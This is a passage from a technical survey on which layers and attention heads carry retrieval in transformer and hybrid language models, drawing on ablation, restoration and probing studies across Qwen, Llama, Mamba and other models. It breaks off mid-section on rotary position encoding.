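Bick and colleagues ran something close to a restoration experiment. They replaced the attention in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B with Mamba-2, trained each replacement separately, and then put back one original layer at a time. The all-Mamba version scored 33% on MMLU. Putting back layer 17, which contains the aggregate head, raised this to 50%. Putting back any other layer, including layer 16, which contains the gather head, raised the score only slightly or lowered it.

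They then put back individual heads. Restoring only head 24 of layer 17 raised the score to 44%, and adding head 27 brought it to 50%, the same as restoring all 32 heads in the layer. MMLU questions are much shorter than the texts in most needle tests, so this result is more about exact lookup than distance.

The two steps need not occur in neighbouring layers. Bick and colleagues point out that pruning from the end is less effective at finding the two layers when other layers lie between them.

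### Hybrid models without their attention

Hybrid models are a natural test of whether retrieval needs attention, because they are trained from the start to divide the work between attention and a fixed-size state. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two RecurrentGemma models, whose attention covers the latest 2,048 tokens. When all attention heads were disabled during the answer, none of the models found a needle in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Repeating the text and question in the prompt, a technique meant to help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval.

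Most heads were dispensable, though. Michalak and Abreu kept the k heads per layer with the most concentrated attention, which they measured by entropy:

H = −Σ aₜ log₂ aₜ

Here aₜ is the head's attention weight on token t. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10 bits. In Jamba, keeping five of the 32 heads in each attention layer preserved nearly perfect retrieval. MMLU accuracy fell by six points with only these heads and by about 42 points with none. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, disabling all heads lowered the score by only about seven points.

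The 15% figure is approximate. The paper reports Jamba's collapse at six heads per layer in one passage and four in another. The selection also happens while the model runs, so different heads may survive at different moments. A head that always attends to the first token also has low entropy, so some of the surviving heads may do no retrieving.

In RecurrentGemma-2B, Michalak and Abreu changed the attention weights directly. The intact model found 50.3% of the needles. Hiding the needle from attention while the model wrote its answer lowered this to 3.7%, and restricting attention to the needle at that stage raised it to 85.7%. Removing all attention while the model read the prompt also raised the score, to 68.8%, so the recurrent layers could evidently process the text well enough for attention to retrieve from it later.

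Perplexity depends more on the other half of a hybrid. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed either all the attention or all the linear attention from two small models:

| Model | Intact perplexity | Without attention | Without linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 625 | 268,337 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 17.7 | 295 |

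The Qwen comparison is uneven because it removes six attention layers in one case and 18 layers, including layer 0, in the other. Both removals also take out the layers' feed-forward sublayers. As a control, Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers. Perplexity rose to 204,370 when these included layer 0 and averaged about 350 when they did not, which is less than the 625 for removing the six attention layers. Much of the difference between the two Qwen figures may therefore come from layer 0 and the number of layers removed.

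Falcon-H1 allows a fairer comparison because each of its 36 layers runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side. Borobia and colleagues switched off each one separately, leaving the feed-forward sublayers intact. Perplexity rose 53-fold without Mamba-2 and about threefold without attention, so ordinary prediction in this model depends much more on Mamba-2's fixed-size state than on attention. The study used short prompts and did not test retrieval.

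Borobia and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B and found that removing attention layer 15 caused the largest average loss on MMLU and a set of science questions, ahead of layer 0. Zeng and colleagues identified the same layer as the first main attention layer to perform key-value lookup in this model. Since MMLU also involves looking up a letter, the two results support each other.

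### What the linear layers contribute to a lookup

Michalak and Abreu conclude that only attention performs retrieval. Their ablations show that attention is necessary, but the linear layers could still help decide what it retrieves. Zeng and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.5-9B using two prompts with the same list of word pairs, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". At the last position of the "ginger" prompt, they replaced the output of the linear attention in layers 16 to 18 with its output from the "banana" prompt. The model then gave the answer for "banana" in 99% of such cases.

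The answers stay correct without these layers, so an ablation score based on accuracy would be zero for them. In the intact model, though, they supply the query that the attention in layer 19 uses to find the entry. When they are removed, later attention layers can compensate because later linear layers carry a weaker version of the same information. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less redundancy, removing the corresponding three layers lowered accuracy to 13%.

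Zeng and colleagues also clarified why lookup fails without the linear attention in layers 0 to 2. They replaced this group of layers with a fixed linear map that acts on each token separately and so moves no information between positions. Lookup accuracy returned to 100%, but perplexity was 44.7, compared with 10.6 in the intact model. Lookup therefore needs the first layers to put tokens into a form that later layers can use, but doesn't need them to retrieve anything.

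Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar division of work in questions that require two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must find "Alice" before it can find "garden". In the hybrid model Nemotron-H, recurrent layers carry the information about Alice to layer 40, the last attention layer. Eight heads in that layer account for nearly all of the second lookup, from "Alice" to "garden". No random set of eight heads they tested had as much effect.

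Retrieval can continue after that layer. Kale and colleagues swapped two people's locations in the memory of the later recurrent layers. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the odds towards the new location, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H. The effect was too small to change the model's first choice in normal operation, and it almost disappeared when the locations were room numbers instead of places. Recurrent memory can therefore contribute to retrieval, but there is little evidence that it supplies exact numbers.

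In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of memory more completely. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a text, then deleted either the key-value cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. With only the cache, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy on exact lookup, and with only the recurrent state they scored zero. But the recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of their ability to follow an instruction such as "Answer only in French", while the cache alone preserved about 1%.

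Deleting half of a model's memory creates an unusual situation, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the first text in the language that the second text requested. So besides storing nearby words, the recurrent state carries general information over long distances, as in the rental-contract example, but without the exact details.

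### When a layer is too coarse a unit

Designers of hybrids usually choose between full and linear attention for a whole layer, so a layer score suits their purpose. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* reports that the placement of the attention layers determines whether a 340-million-parameter hybrid can recall details at all, although it barely changes ordinary language scores. The study used probes to read the correct answer from the internal vectors at every layer. At the position where the model has to answer, the probes' accuracy jumped sharply at a particular layer, but only in models that could recall. A few heads produced the jump, and some of them could be detected only from what they added to the answer, as with LOCOS.

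A layer score is less suitable for explaining how a model retrieves. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, if 5% of the heads were retrieval heads, there would be about 51 of them. If these were placed at random, about 26 of the 32 layers would contain at least one, so having a retrieval head hardly distinguishes one layer from another. The strength of the heads matters, and so does whether other heads can replace them. A layer with one essential head can have the same score as a layer with ten weak ones, but only in the first case could a designer keep a single attention head and replace the rest.

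*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) applies this idea by keeping only the original transformer's gather and aggregate heads as attention. The resulting hybrids are about as accurate as earlier ones but use far fewer attention heads. A few of the new recurrent heads still affect retrieval, so it does not depend on the attention heads alone.

Building a query can take more than one layer. Zeng and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting the output of layer 16, 17 or 18 alone never changed the answer, but transplanting all three together almost always did. In Granite 4.0-1B, transplanting layer 23 alone redirected 93% of the answers. A profile that only records the effect of removing one layer at a time would not show either result.

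## Whether depth profiles agree across model sizes and families

Measuring a restoration profile takes more than 1,000 GPU hours even for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. If profiles agreed across models, researchers could measure a small model once and use the result for larger models or models from other companies. Published rankings now cover enough models to test roughly whether they do.

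### What a fair comparison needs

Two profiles are comparable only if the task, the ablation and the metric are the same. Layer 1 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ranks first by bypass on key-value lookup, but last by restoration, measured by KL divergence on ordinary text. A bypass profile of one model and a restoration profile of another could therefore differ even if both models worked the same way.

Comparing models of different depths also requires a common scale, such as relative depth. Layer 20 of a 36-layer model has a relative depth of 0.57, roughly matching layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Matching layers this way assumes that a deeper model spreads every stage of its computation over proportionally more layers. That assumption is doubtful near the input, since layer 0 is the first to process the token vectors however many layers follow it.

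The average relative depth of the top layers tolerates small shifts between models, but an average of 0.5 can come from one group in the middle or from two groups at the ends. Counting shared layers is stricter. If K of L layers count as top layers in each model, two random selections share K²/L of them on average. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

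Here n is the number of layers and d is the difference between a layer's ranks in the two models. If the models have different depths, each layer of the shallower model must be matched with the layer at the nearest relative depth in the deeper one. This is a harsh test, because nearby layers can have very different ranks. For example, restoration ranks layer 20 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first but layer 18 only 27th.

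Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two profiles treated as vectors, is a poor choice for bypass scores. Suppose layer 0 has 60% of the total in both profiles, and each profile divides the rest equally among ten layers that score zero in the other. The profiles overlap only at layer 0, but their cosine similarity is 0.96. Abbes and colleagues used this measure to compare each model's bypass profiles for different tasks. In nine of ten transformers, every pair of tasks had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, which also has the smallest share in layer 0.

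Layer rankings can also differ for the same model. Chen and colleagues and Lan and colleagues both ranked the layers of Qwen3-1.7B by restoration. Chen and colleagues' ranking has a correlation of 0.61 with the one Lan and colleagues obtained using Gated DeltaNet, and layer 0 is fifth in one and 26th in the other. Differences between two models' rankings may therefore come partly from the training setup used for scoring.

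### Two families at about the same size

Li and colleagues applied the same scores to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28. On the task of summing several looked-up values, the highest-ranked quarter of the layers, apart from layers 0 and 1, lies between layers 18 and 27 in Qwen (relative depth 0.51 to 0.77) and between layers 5 and 16 in Llama (0.19 to 0.59). The table gives the average relative depth of the top quarter for each score, again without layers 0 and 1.

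| Score | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass, key-value lookup | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Bypass, summing | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Bypass, summing with aliases | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Bypass, variable tracking | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Bypass, word counting | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Bypass, perplexity | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Restoration | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Greedy removal | 0.68 | 0.31 |

Llama's layers come earlier in every row, usually by about a quarter of the model's depth or more. For perplexity, the averages don't show that Qwen's layers are all close to the output (27 and 30 to 35), while Llama's are split between the two ends of the model (2, 3, 24, 26 and 27).

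When layers are paired by relative depth, the correlation between the two models is 0.10 for lookup, 0.22 for restoration and 0.36 for perplexity. With 28 pairs, a correlation beyond ±0.37 would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so none of the three is clear evidence of agreement.

In both Llama and Qwen, some of the layers that matter most for lookup are among those that matter least for ordinary prediction. In Llama, the three layers whose bypass raises perplexity least are 7, 8 and 11, which rank second, fifth and sixth for lookup. In Qwen, the four layers that matter least for perplexity are 17, 18, 19 and 21, and layers 17, 18 and 19 are among the top eight for lookup. The contrast is weaker in Llama, where the full rankings for lookup and perplexity have a correlation of −0.02, compared with −0.38 in Qwen.

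The ranks of five Llama layers, out of 28, show how much the scores differ within one model:

| Layer | Relative depth | Lookup | Summing | Perplexity | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 3rd | 6th | 14th | 3rd |
| 7 | 0.26 | 2nd | 5th | 27th | 22nd |
| 8 | 0.30 | 5th | 12th | 28th | 2nd |
| 14 | 0.52 | 7th | 4th | 10th | 1st |
| 27 | 1.00 | 27th | 13th | 3rd | 20th |

Layer 8 is the best candidate for a layer that specialises in long-range retrieval. Lookup depends on it, while ordinary prediction depends on it much less than on other layers, and a converted model benefits from full attention there. Layer 7 resembles layer 18 in Qwen, because bypassing it harms lookup but linear attention can apparently replace its full attention.

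The two models differ in depth, training data, and how they split numbers into tokens. Qwen2.5 treats every digit as a token, whereas Llama 3 groups up to three digits, so copying "48213" takes five steps in Qwen2.5 and two in Llama 3.

The models also differ in how they were made. Meta produced Llama-3.2-3B by pruning the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and then training the result to match the outputs of larger Llama models. Removing four layers could move layer 17 of the original, at relative depth 0.55, to anywhere between 0.48 and 0.63. That shift is too small to explain a difference of 0.25, but the later training may also have moved functions between layers. With one model per family, it is impossible to say which of these differences matters.

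### Groups of neighbouring layers

The layers selected by restoration also cluster differently in the two models. As the number of full-attention layers grows, Qwen's selected layers form three groups, around layers 3 to 5, 19 to 22 and 31 to 33. Llama's selected layers form one main group, at layers 12 to 18, with a few others nearer the ends of the model.

Li and colleagues measured this by counting pairs of consecutive layers that are both selected. If K of L layers are selected at random, the expected number of such pairs is K(K − 1)/L.

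| Model | Selected layers | Consecutive pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 9 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 12 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14 | 6 | 6.5 |

The evidence for grouping is good only in Qwen. Choosing 12 of its 36 layers at random gives seven or more consecutive pairs less than 2% of the time, but choosing seven of 28 layers at random gives three or more about 14% of the time.

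Neighbouring layers could both score high because they do the same job, in which case keeping both would waste full attention. To test this, Li's group chose Qwen's nine layers one after another and lowered a layer's score I(l) if it was close to layers already in the selection S:

Ĩ(l) = I(l) − λ Σⱼ∈S exp(−|l − j| / σ)

λ sets the strength of the penalty and σ sets its reach. Without a penalty, the hybrid scored 87.1% on RULER. The mildest penalty replaced layers 19 and 21 with layers 3 and 10, and the score fell to 85.1%, so layers 19 and 21 contribute something their neighbours don't. The three stronger penalties gave scores between 82.4% and 83.3%. All four spread-out selections still did far better than even spacing, which scored 69.0%, so finding the right regions matters more than keeping the groups intact.

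### Small Qwen3 models

Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 28 layers, so they can be compared layer by layer. Lan and colleagues ranked the layers of both with three methods, using Gated DeltaNet as the substitute each time. The table compares each method's two rankings.

| Method | Shared layers in the top seven | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | 6 | 0.98 |
| FlashMorph | 4 | 0.78 |
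| HALO score | 2 | 0.05 |
| *Expected by chance* | 1.75 | 0 |

The two models have nearly the same profile when measured by restoration, but their HALO rankings are no more alike than two random rankings. HALO ranks layer 10 first in the smaller model and last in the larger one, and layer 5 second in the smaller model and 27th in the larger one. The HALO score is unstable because it divides by a difference in commonsense accuracy that can be close to zero. This instability is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than a real difference between the models, which would probably have appeared in the restoration rankings too.

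Despite these differences, layer 21, at relative depth 0.78, is among the top four in all six rankings. Restoration and FlashMorph each rank layers 5, 7 and 27 among the five least useful places for full attention in both models.

For these two models, the method affects the ranking more than the size does. Within Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation between restoration and FlashMorph is 0.52, lower than either method's correlation with itself across the two sizes. For example, FlashMorph ranks layer 1 first in both models, while restoration ranks it 21st in one and 20th in the other.

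The close match in restoration suggests a shortcut, since a designer could score the 0.6-billion-parameter model and use the selected layers in the larger one. The two selections differ by only one layer, with layer 22 in one and layer 11 in the other. But these models come from the same generation and have the same depth, so this is the easiest case for a transfer.

### Larger Qwen3 models

For larger Qwen3 models, the rankings with the widest coverage use the HALO score. In the table, the selections for the first three models come from Chen and colleagues, and the one for Qwen3-30B-A3B comes from Lan and colleagues. All use Lightning Attention as the substitute. The last three columns show how many of the top-ranked quarter of layers fall in each range of relative depth.

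| Model | Top quarter of the layers | Up to 0.33 | 0.34–0.66 | 0.67–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2, 3, 6, 8, 9, 21, 25 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0, 1, 7, 14, 15, 22, 24, 33, 34 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10, 24, 33, 34 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5, 8, 12, 18, 19, 22, 34, 36, 41, 42, 43, 45 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The selected layers sit at different depths in different models, with no steady trend by size. In the 1.7B and 8B models, most are near the input. In the 4B model they are spread evenly, and in the 30B model half are in the last third.

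The 4B and 8B models, which both have 36 layers, share five of their top nine layers (1, 7, 24, 33 and 34). Two random sets of nine would share at least five layers less than 3% of the time. The rankings otherwise hardly agree, with a correlation of 0.15 across all layers and 0.24 without layer 0. Because the score is so unstable in the smaller models, the five shared layers are better evidence of a common pattern than the differences are of a real change with model size.

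In Qwen3-30B-A3B, FlashMorph selects mostly early layers. Eight of its 12 are among layers 0 to 8, and the others are 26, 37, 38 and 42. Three of the 12 are also in the HALO selection, exactly the number expected by chance. Unlike the other models, Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through only some of its feed-forward weights. Neither selection led to good retrieval on the hardest needle test, so they are weak evidence of where this model, the largest of the group, retrieves.

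### Across generations and families

In the restoration results, the main group in both small Qwen3 models is layers 18 to 21, a relative depth of 0.67 to 0.78. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the main group is at 0.54 to 0.63. The average depth of the selected layers is similar in all three models, at 0.65, 0.59 and 0.62. But when layers are paired by relative depth, the correlation between Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B is only 0.20. The general region is therefore much more consistent across the Qwen models than the individual layers are.

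Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 28 layers like Qwen3-1.7B, so no pairing is necessary. With Gated DeltaNet as the substitute in both cases, restoration selects these layers:

| Model | Seven highest-ranked layers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6, 11, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2, 5, 8, 12, 13, 14, 15 |

The Llama model shares no selected layer with either Qwen3 model, and its full ranking has a correlation of 0.14 with that of Qwen3-1.7B. Different groups scored the Llama and Qwen3 models, which may explain part of the gap but cannot explain all of it, because Li's group found a similar shift between Llama and Qwen2.5 with a single procedure. Copying layer numbers from a Qwen model to a Llama model of the same depth would miss every layer that restoration selects.

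The order of the methods is more stable than the layers they select. Li and colleagues converted Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with full attention in a quarter of the layers and measured RULER scores:

| How the layers were chosen | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | 54.1% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Bypass, summing task | 51.0% | 63.9% | 74.5% |
| Even spacing | 47.8% | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| Bypass, perplexity | 42.7% | 51.0% | 65.4% |
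| *Original model* | 87.4% | 91.7% | 94.5% |

At all three sizes, restoration finds the best layers for retrieval, and the layers that matter most for perplexity do worse at retrieval than evenly spaced ones. The distinction between retrieval and ordinary prediction therefore holds across sizes, even if the layers' locations change.

### Bypass profiles from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters

Abbes and colleagues cover the widest range of sizes. They bypassed every layer of ten transformers and four Mamba models and averaged the results over ten tasks, so their profiles show which layers a model needs in general. The table gives layer 0's share of the total increase in loss, and the correlation between Necessity (the damage from bypassing a layer) and Plasticity (how much fine-tuning changes that layer).

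| Model | Layers | Layer 0's share | Necessity and Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 89% | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 94% | −0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 61% | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 60% | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 60% | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 60% | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32% | −0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 49% | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 54% | −0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 61% | +0.01 |
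| Mamba-130M | 24 | 30% | +0.22 |
| Mamba-370M | 48 | 29% | +0.22 |
| Mamba-790M | 48 | 9% | +0.25 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 64 | 7% | +0.28 |

In every transformer, layer 0's share is many times what an even split across layers would give it. As model size increases, this share falls from about 90% to 60% in Qwen3 but rises from 32% to 61% in Llama, so someone who studied only one family could easily have mistaken its trend for a general effect of size.

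The values in the last column are closer to zero for the largest transformers. The paper attributes this to a change in Plasticity, because fine-tuning these models also changes early layers, while Necessity stays concentrated near the input. Qwen3-32B fits this explanation, with large changes in layers 4 to 6 as well as 60 to 63. Llama-3.1-70B fits it less well, because the paper's summary of the model's typical pattern lists only layers 64 to 79.

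Apart from layer 0, the layers with the highest Necessity are scattered:

| Model | Typical top layers besides layer 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7, 11–13, 24 | 0.20, 0.31–0.37, 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6, 8, 17, 29, 30 | 0.15, 0.21, 0.44, 0.74, 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1, 6, 45–48, 63 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.71–0.76, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 2, 7, 14, 31 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.23, 0.45, 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13–19, 35, 73 | 0.16–0.24, 0.44, 0.92 |

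Four of the five models have a top-ranked layer at a relative depth between 0.15 and 0.25. Each model's list includes at least five other layers, so this could easily be chance.

### Lists for SQuAD and LongBench

The ten tasks include SQuAD and questions about long documents from the benchmark LongBench. Most of the layer lists for these tasks rank layers by Plasticity. The list for Qwen3-8B on SQuAD, for example, consists of layers 28 and 31 to 35. Fine-tuning on SQuAD changed these layers most, but that isn't evidence that the model retrieves there. The scores next to the lists are mostly perplexities measured after fine-tuning the selected layers, so they don't show what the model loses without those layers.

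Abbes and colleagues also list the highest-ranked layers by ablation for two models. In Qwen3-32B, the top eight are 0, 1, 6, 38, 48, 52, 60 and 61 for SQuAD and 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 53, 60 and 61 for LongBench. The five shared layers are important for other tasks too. Layers 0 and 6 are in the lists for all ten tasks, layer 1 is in nine, layer 60 in seven and layer 61 in six.

Layer 38, at relative depth 0.60, appears only in the SQuAD list, and layers 4 and 5 appear only in the LongBench list. A layer that retrieves details from any text should appear in both. The lists therefore do not identify a retrieval layer, although one could exist further down the rankings. The rankings are based on the loss on each task, which also depends on predicting grammatical and otherwise likely answers.

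The lists for Mamba-790M are even less specific. Its top five layers for SQuAD are the same as for two commonsense tests, and its top five for LongBench are the same as for programming, school mathematics and general knowledge.

### State-space and hybrid models

In the Mamba models, the most necessary layers are mostly at the two ends. They are layers 0, 1, 34, 46 and 47 of 48 in Mamba-790M, and layers 0, 35, 44, 60 and 61 of 64 in Mamba-2.8B. The perplexity profiles of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also emphasise both ends. Since the Mamba models have no attention, attention is not needed to produce such a profile. A more likely reason is that all these models must turn tokens into a usable form at the start and prepare a prediction at the end.

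The positive correlation between Necessity and Plasticity in Mamba does not appear in all models with a fixed-size state. It is +0.54 in RWKV6-3B but −0.02 in Falcon-Mamba-7B. The Falcon-Mamba-7B result suggests that the pattern may weaken in larger state-space models, as it does in larger transformers, but it is a single case.

Zamba2-2.7B contains both attention and Mamba layers, so comparing them within this model keeps the training data the same. Nine of its 54 layers (16.7%) include attention, and the other 45 use only Mamba. The nine attention layers account for 10.4% of the total Necessity, so bypassing one does, on average, about 60% as much damage as bypassing a Mamba-only layer.

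Abbes and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the two components. Layer position could explain part of it, because the first layer, which often contributes most to such totals, uses Mamba. The result is compatible with the evidence that attention does the exact copying in hybrids, since most of the ten tasks require little long-range copying. Ordinary prediction in Falcon-H1 also depended more on the fixed-size state than on attention.

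### How many models support each pattern

The finding that layer 0 is necessary has the broadest support. It holds in all ten transformers that Abbes and colleagues tested and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The importance of layer 1 is less consistent across models. The layer ranks first for lookup in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but ninth in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether layer 0 needs full attention. Restoration puts layer 0 outside the top half in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and, in Lan's rankings with Gated DeltaNet, both small Qwen3 models. The exception is the run by Chen and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B, which ranks it fifth.

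Retrieval also depends on a small part of each model, but how small depends on the model's size. Wu and colleagues found that only about 3–6% of the heads were retrieval heads in models from four families. In Qwen2.5, full attention in the best quarter of the layers preserves most of the RULER score for the 3B and 7B models, but not for the 1.5B model. Even with full attention in a third of its layers, the 1.5B model scores 69.5%, compared with 91.1% for the 7B model. Smaller models may spread retrieval over more layers, or their linear layers may be worse substitutes for full attention because they have less capacity.

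The evidence on location is weaker because it comes from different methods, but the Qwen models are fairly consistent:

| Model | Layer with strong evidence for retrieval | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 and 20 | 0.56 and 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B | 21 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 0.55 |
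| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8 and 14 | 0.30 and 0.52 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 8 and 10 | 0.26 and 0.32 |

In the Qwen models, these layers lie at depths between 0.56 and 0.78. The range is less precise for the two Qwen3.5 hybrids because they have full attention only in every fourth layer. The Llama models vary more, from 0.26 to 0.55. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both have a candidate layer just past the middle, but they are not independent examples because the 3B model was derived from the 8B model by pruning.

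Researchers could reasonably start looking between about 0.55 and 0.8 of the way through the layers of a new Qwen model of similar size, but they would have to measure the profile again for another model family.

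## How retrieval layers form in training and change with fine-tuning

The retrieval layers of Qwen and Llama models sit at different depths, and researchers cannot find out why by comparing finished models. They can learn more by training small models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, or by measuring a model's retrieval before and after fine-tuning.

### Where retrieval settles in new hybrids

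In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained hybrid models with full attention in every second layer. The other layers use a sliding window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, or one of three kinds of linear attention. Most of their tests use models with 18 layers and 217 million parameters, trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

To find out which layers carry distant information, the ablation limited either the full-attention layers or the other layers to about 2,048 tokens. The effect was measured with LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only tokens for which distant text helps. A token counts if the reference model, Llama-3.1-8B, gives it a probability at least 7.4 times higher with the whole text than with a nearby chunk.

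Limiting the full-attention layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers barely changed it. The second result was inevitable for the hybrids with sliding windows, because none of their windows is wider than 2,048 tokens. It is more informative for the hybrids with linear attention, whose state could have carried details from distant tokens but evidently carried few that affected LongPPL.

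Qiao and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to predict which of eight numbers a 16,000-token text contained, using only the vector at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the layer at which accuracy rose most.

| Layers between the full-attention layers | Layer with the largest rise | Relative depth | Probe accuracy before and after |
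|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 128 | 9 | 0.53 | 33% → 77% |
| Window of 512 | 9 | 0.53 | 28% → 86% |
| Window of 2,048 | 9 | 0.53 | 33% → 69% |
| Lightning Attention | 9 | 0.53 | 23% → 67% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9 | 0.53 | 27% → 74% |
| Mamba-2 | 11 | 0.65 | 15% → 62% |
| *None (full attention everywhere)* | 10 | 0.59 | 48% → 95% |

In all six hybrids, the largest rise comes at a full-attention layer just past the middle. Layers 1, 3 and 5 also have full attention, but they bring almost none of this information to the end of the prompt. The depths of the layers with the largest rise are close to those of the retrieval layers in Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen models, although the hybrids are far smaller and had different training data. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the attention limits confirm that the hybrids use what full attention brings in.

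Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, trained Mamba models with a single full-attention layer and varied its position. At both 350 million and 1 billion parameters, the models performed best with the layer in the middle and worst with it at the front. At the front, the layer spread its attention almost evenly over all tokens, so it couldn't pick out one detail. Setting a layer's queries and keys to zero has much the same effect.

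Bae and colleagues judged these positions by loss and accuracy on general tasks, not by retrieval. They ran needle tests only on hybrids with attention in the middle. Two full-attention layers among 13 were enough for good retrieval up to about one and a half times the training length of 8,000 tokens. Retrieval can therefore form with attention in the middle, but the experiment does not show how well it would work with attention elsewhere.

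### Why a wide window can delay retrieval

The hybrids trained by Qiao and colleagues had almost the same ordinary loss regardless of what their other layers used. Their LongPPL differed much more early in training and was worst with 2,048-token windows, but the gap largely closed with more training.

Qiao and colleagues call the delay Large-Window Laziness. They attribute it to the wide window already covering most of the earlier text that helps predict the next token. The model can then lower its loss without looking further back, so the full-attention layers receive little training signal for distant retrieval. With a 128-token window, much more of the useful text lies outside, and only full attention can reach it.

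They estimated how much earlier text matters by measuring how strongly the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B respond to a token d positions back:

G(d) = average of ‖∂s/∂e‖

Here e is the input vector of that earlier token and s is a summary of the model's output scores at the end of the text. G(d) was still well above its baseline between 512 and 2,048 tokens, but it was flat beyond 2,048 tokens. Because G(d) is an average, it can miss rare tokens that depend entirely on distant text. In the long government reports used for LongPPL, only about 78 of 13,300 tokens counted as helped by distant text.

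Tracking the retrieval heads during training gives more direct evidence. With a 2,048-token window, the heads' attention stayed diffuse for longer, and their query and key matrices took longer to approach their final values. In a separate run of 4,000 steps, the strongest retrieval head received no substantial gradients until about step 1,500. Other heads in the same model had no such delay, so slow training in general is unlikely to be the cause.

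If narrow windows help a model learn retrieval faster, a hybrid with 128-token windows should also learn it sooner than a transformer with full attention in every layer. This was true at 217 million parameters, where the hybrid averaged 50% on RULER's needle tests and the transformer 36%. At 665 million parameters, the hybrid averaged 66% and the transformer 67%. The effect may therefore matter less in larger models, and Qiao and colleagues tested none above a billion parameters.

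The best window also depends on the stage of training. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained hybrids first on texts of 4,000 tokens and then on texts of 32,000. In the first stage, narrow windows gave better results on texts longer than those in training, as Large-Window Laziness would predict. In the second stage, widening the windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens gave the best long-context results.

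Liu and colleagues found that the second stage changed the query and key matrices of the windowed layers much more than those of the full-attention layers. With a 128-token window, most of this learning can improve only the use of nearby text, while the wider window lets it improve the use of more distant text too.

### Removing position encoding from full attention

Most transformers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The attention score then becomes

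qₜ · R(i − t) kᵢ / √d

where R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between positions i and t. The same query and key can therefore match well at one distance and badly at another. Without R, the score depends only on the query and key themselves.

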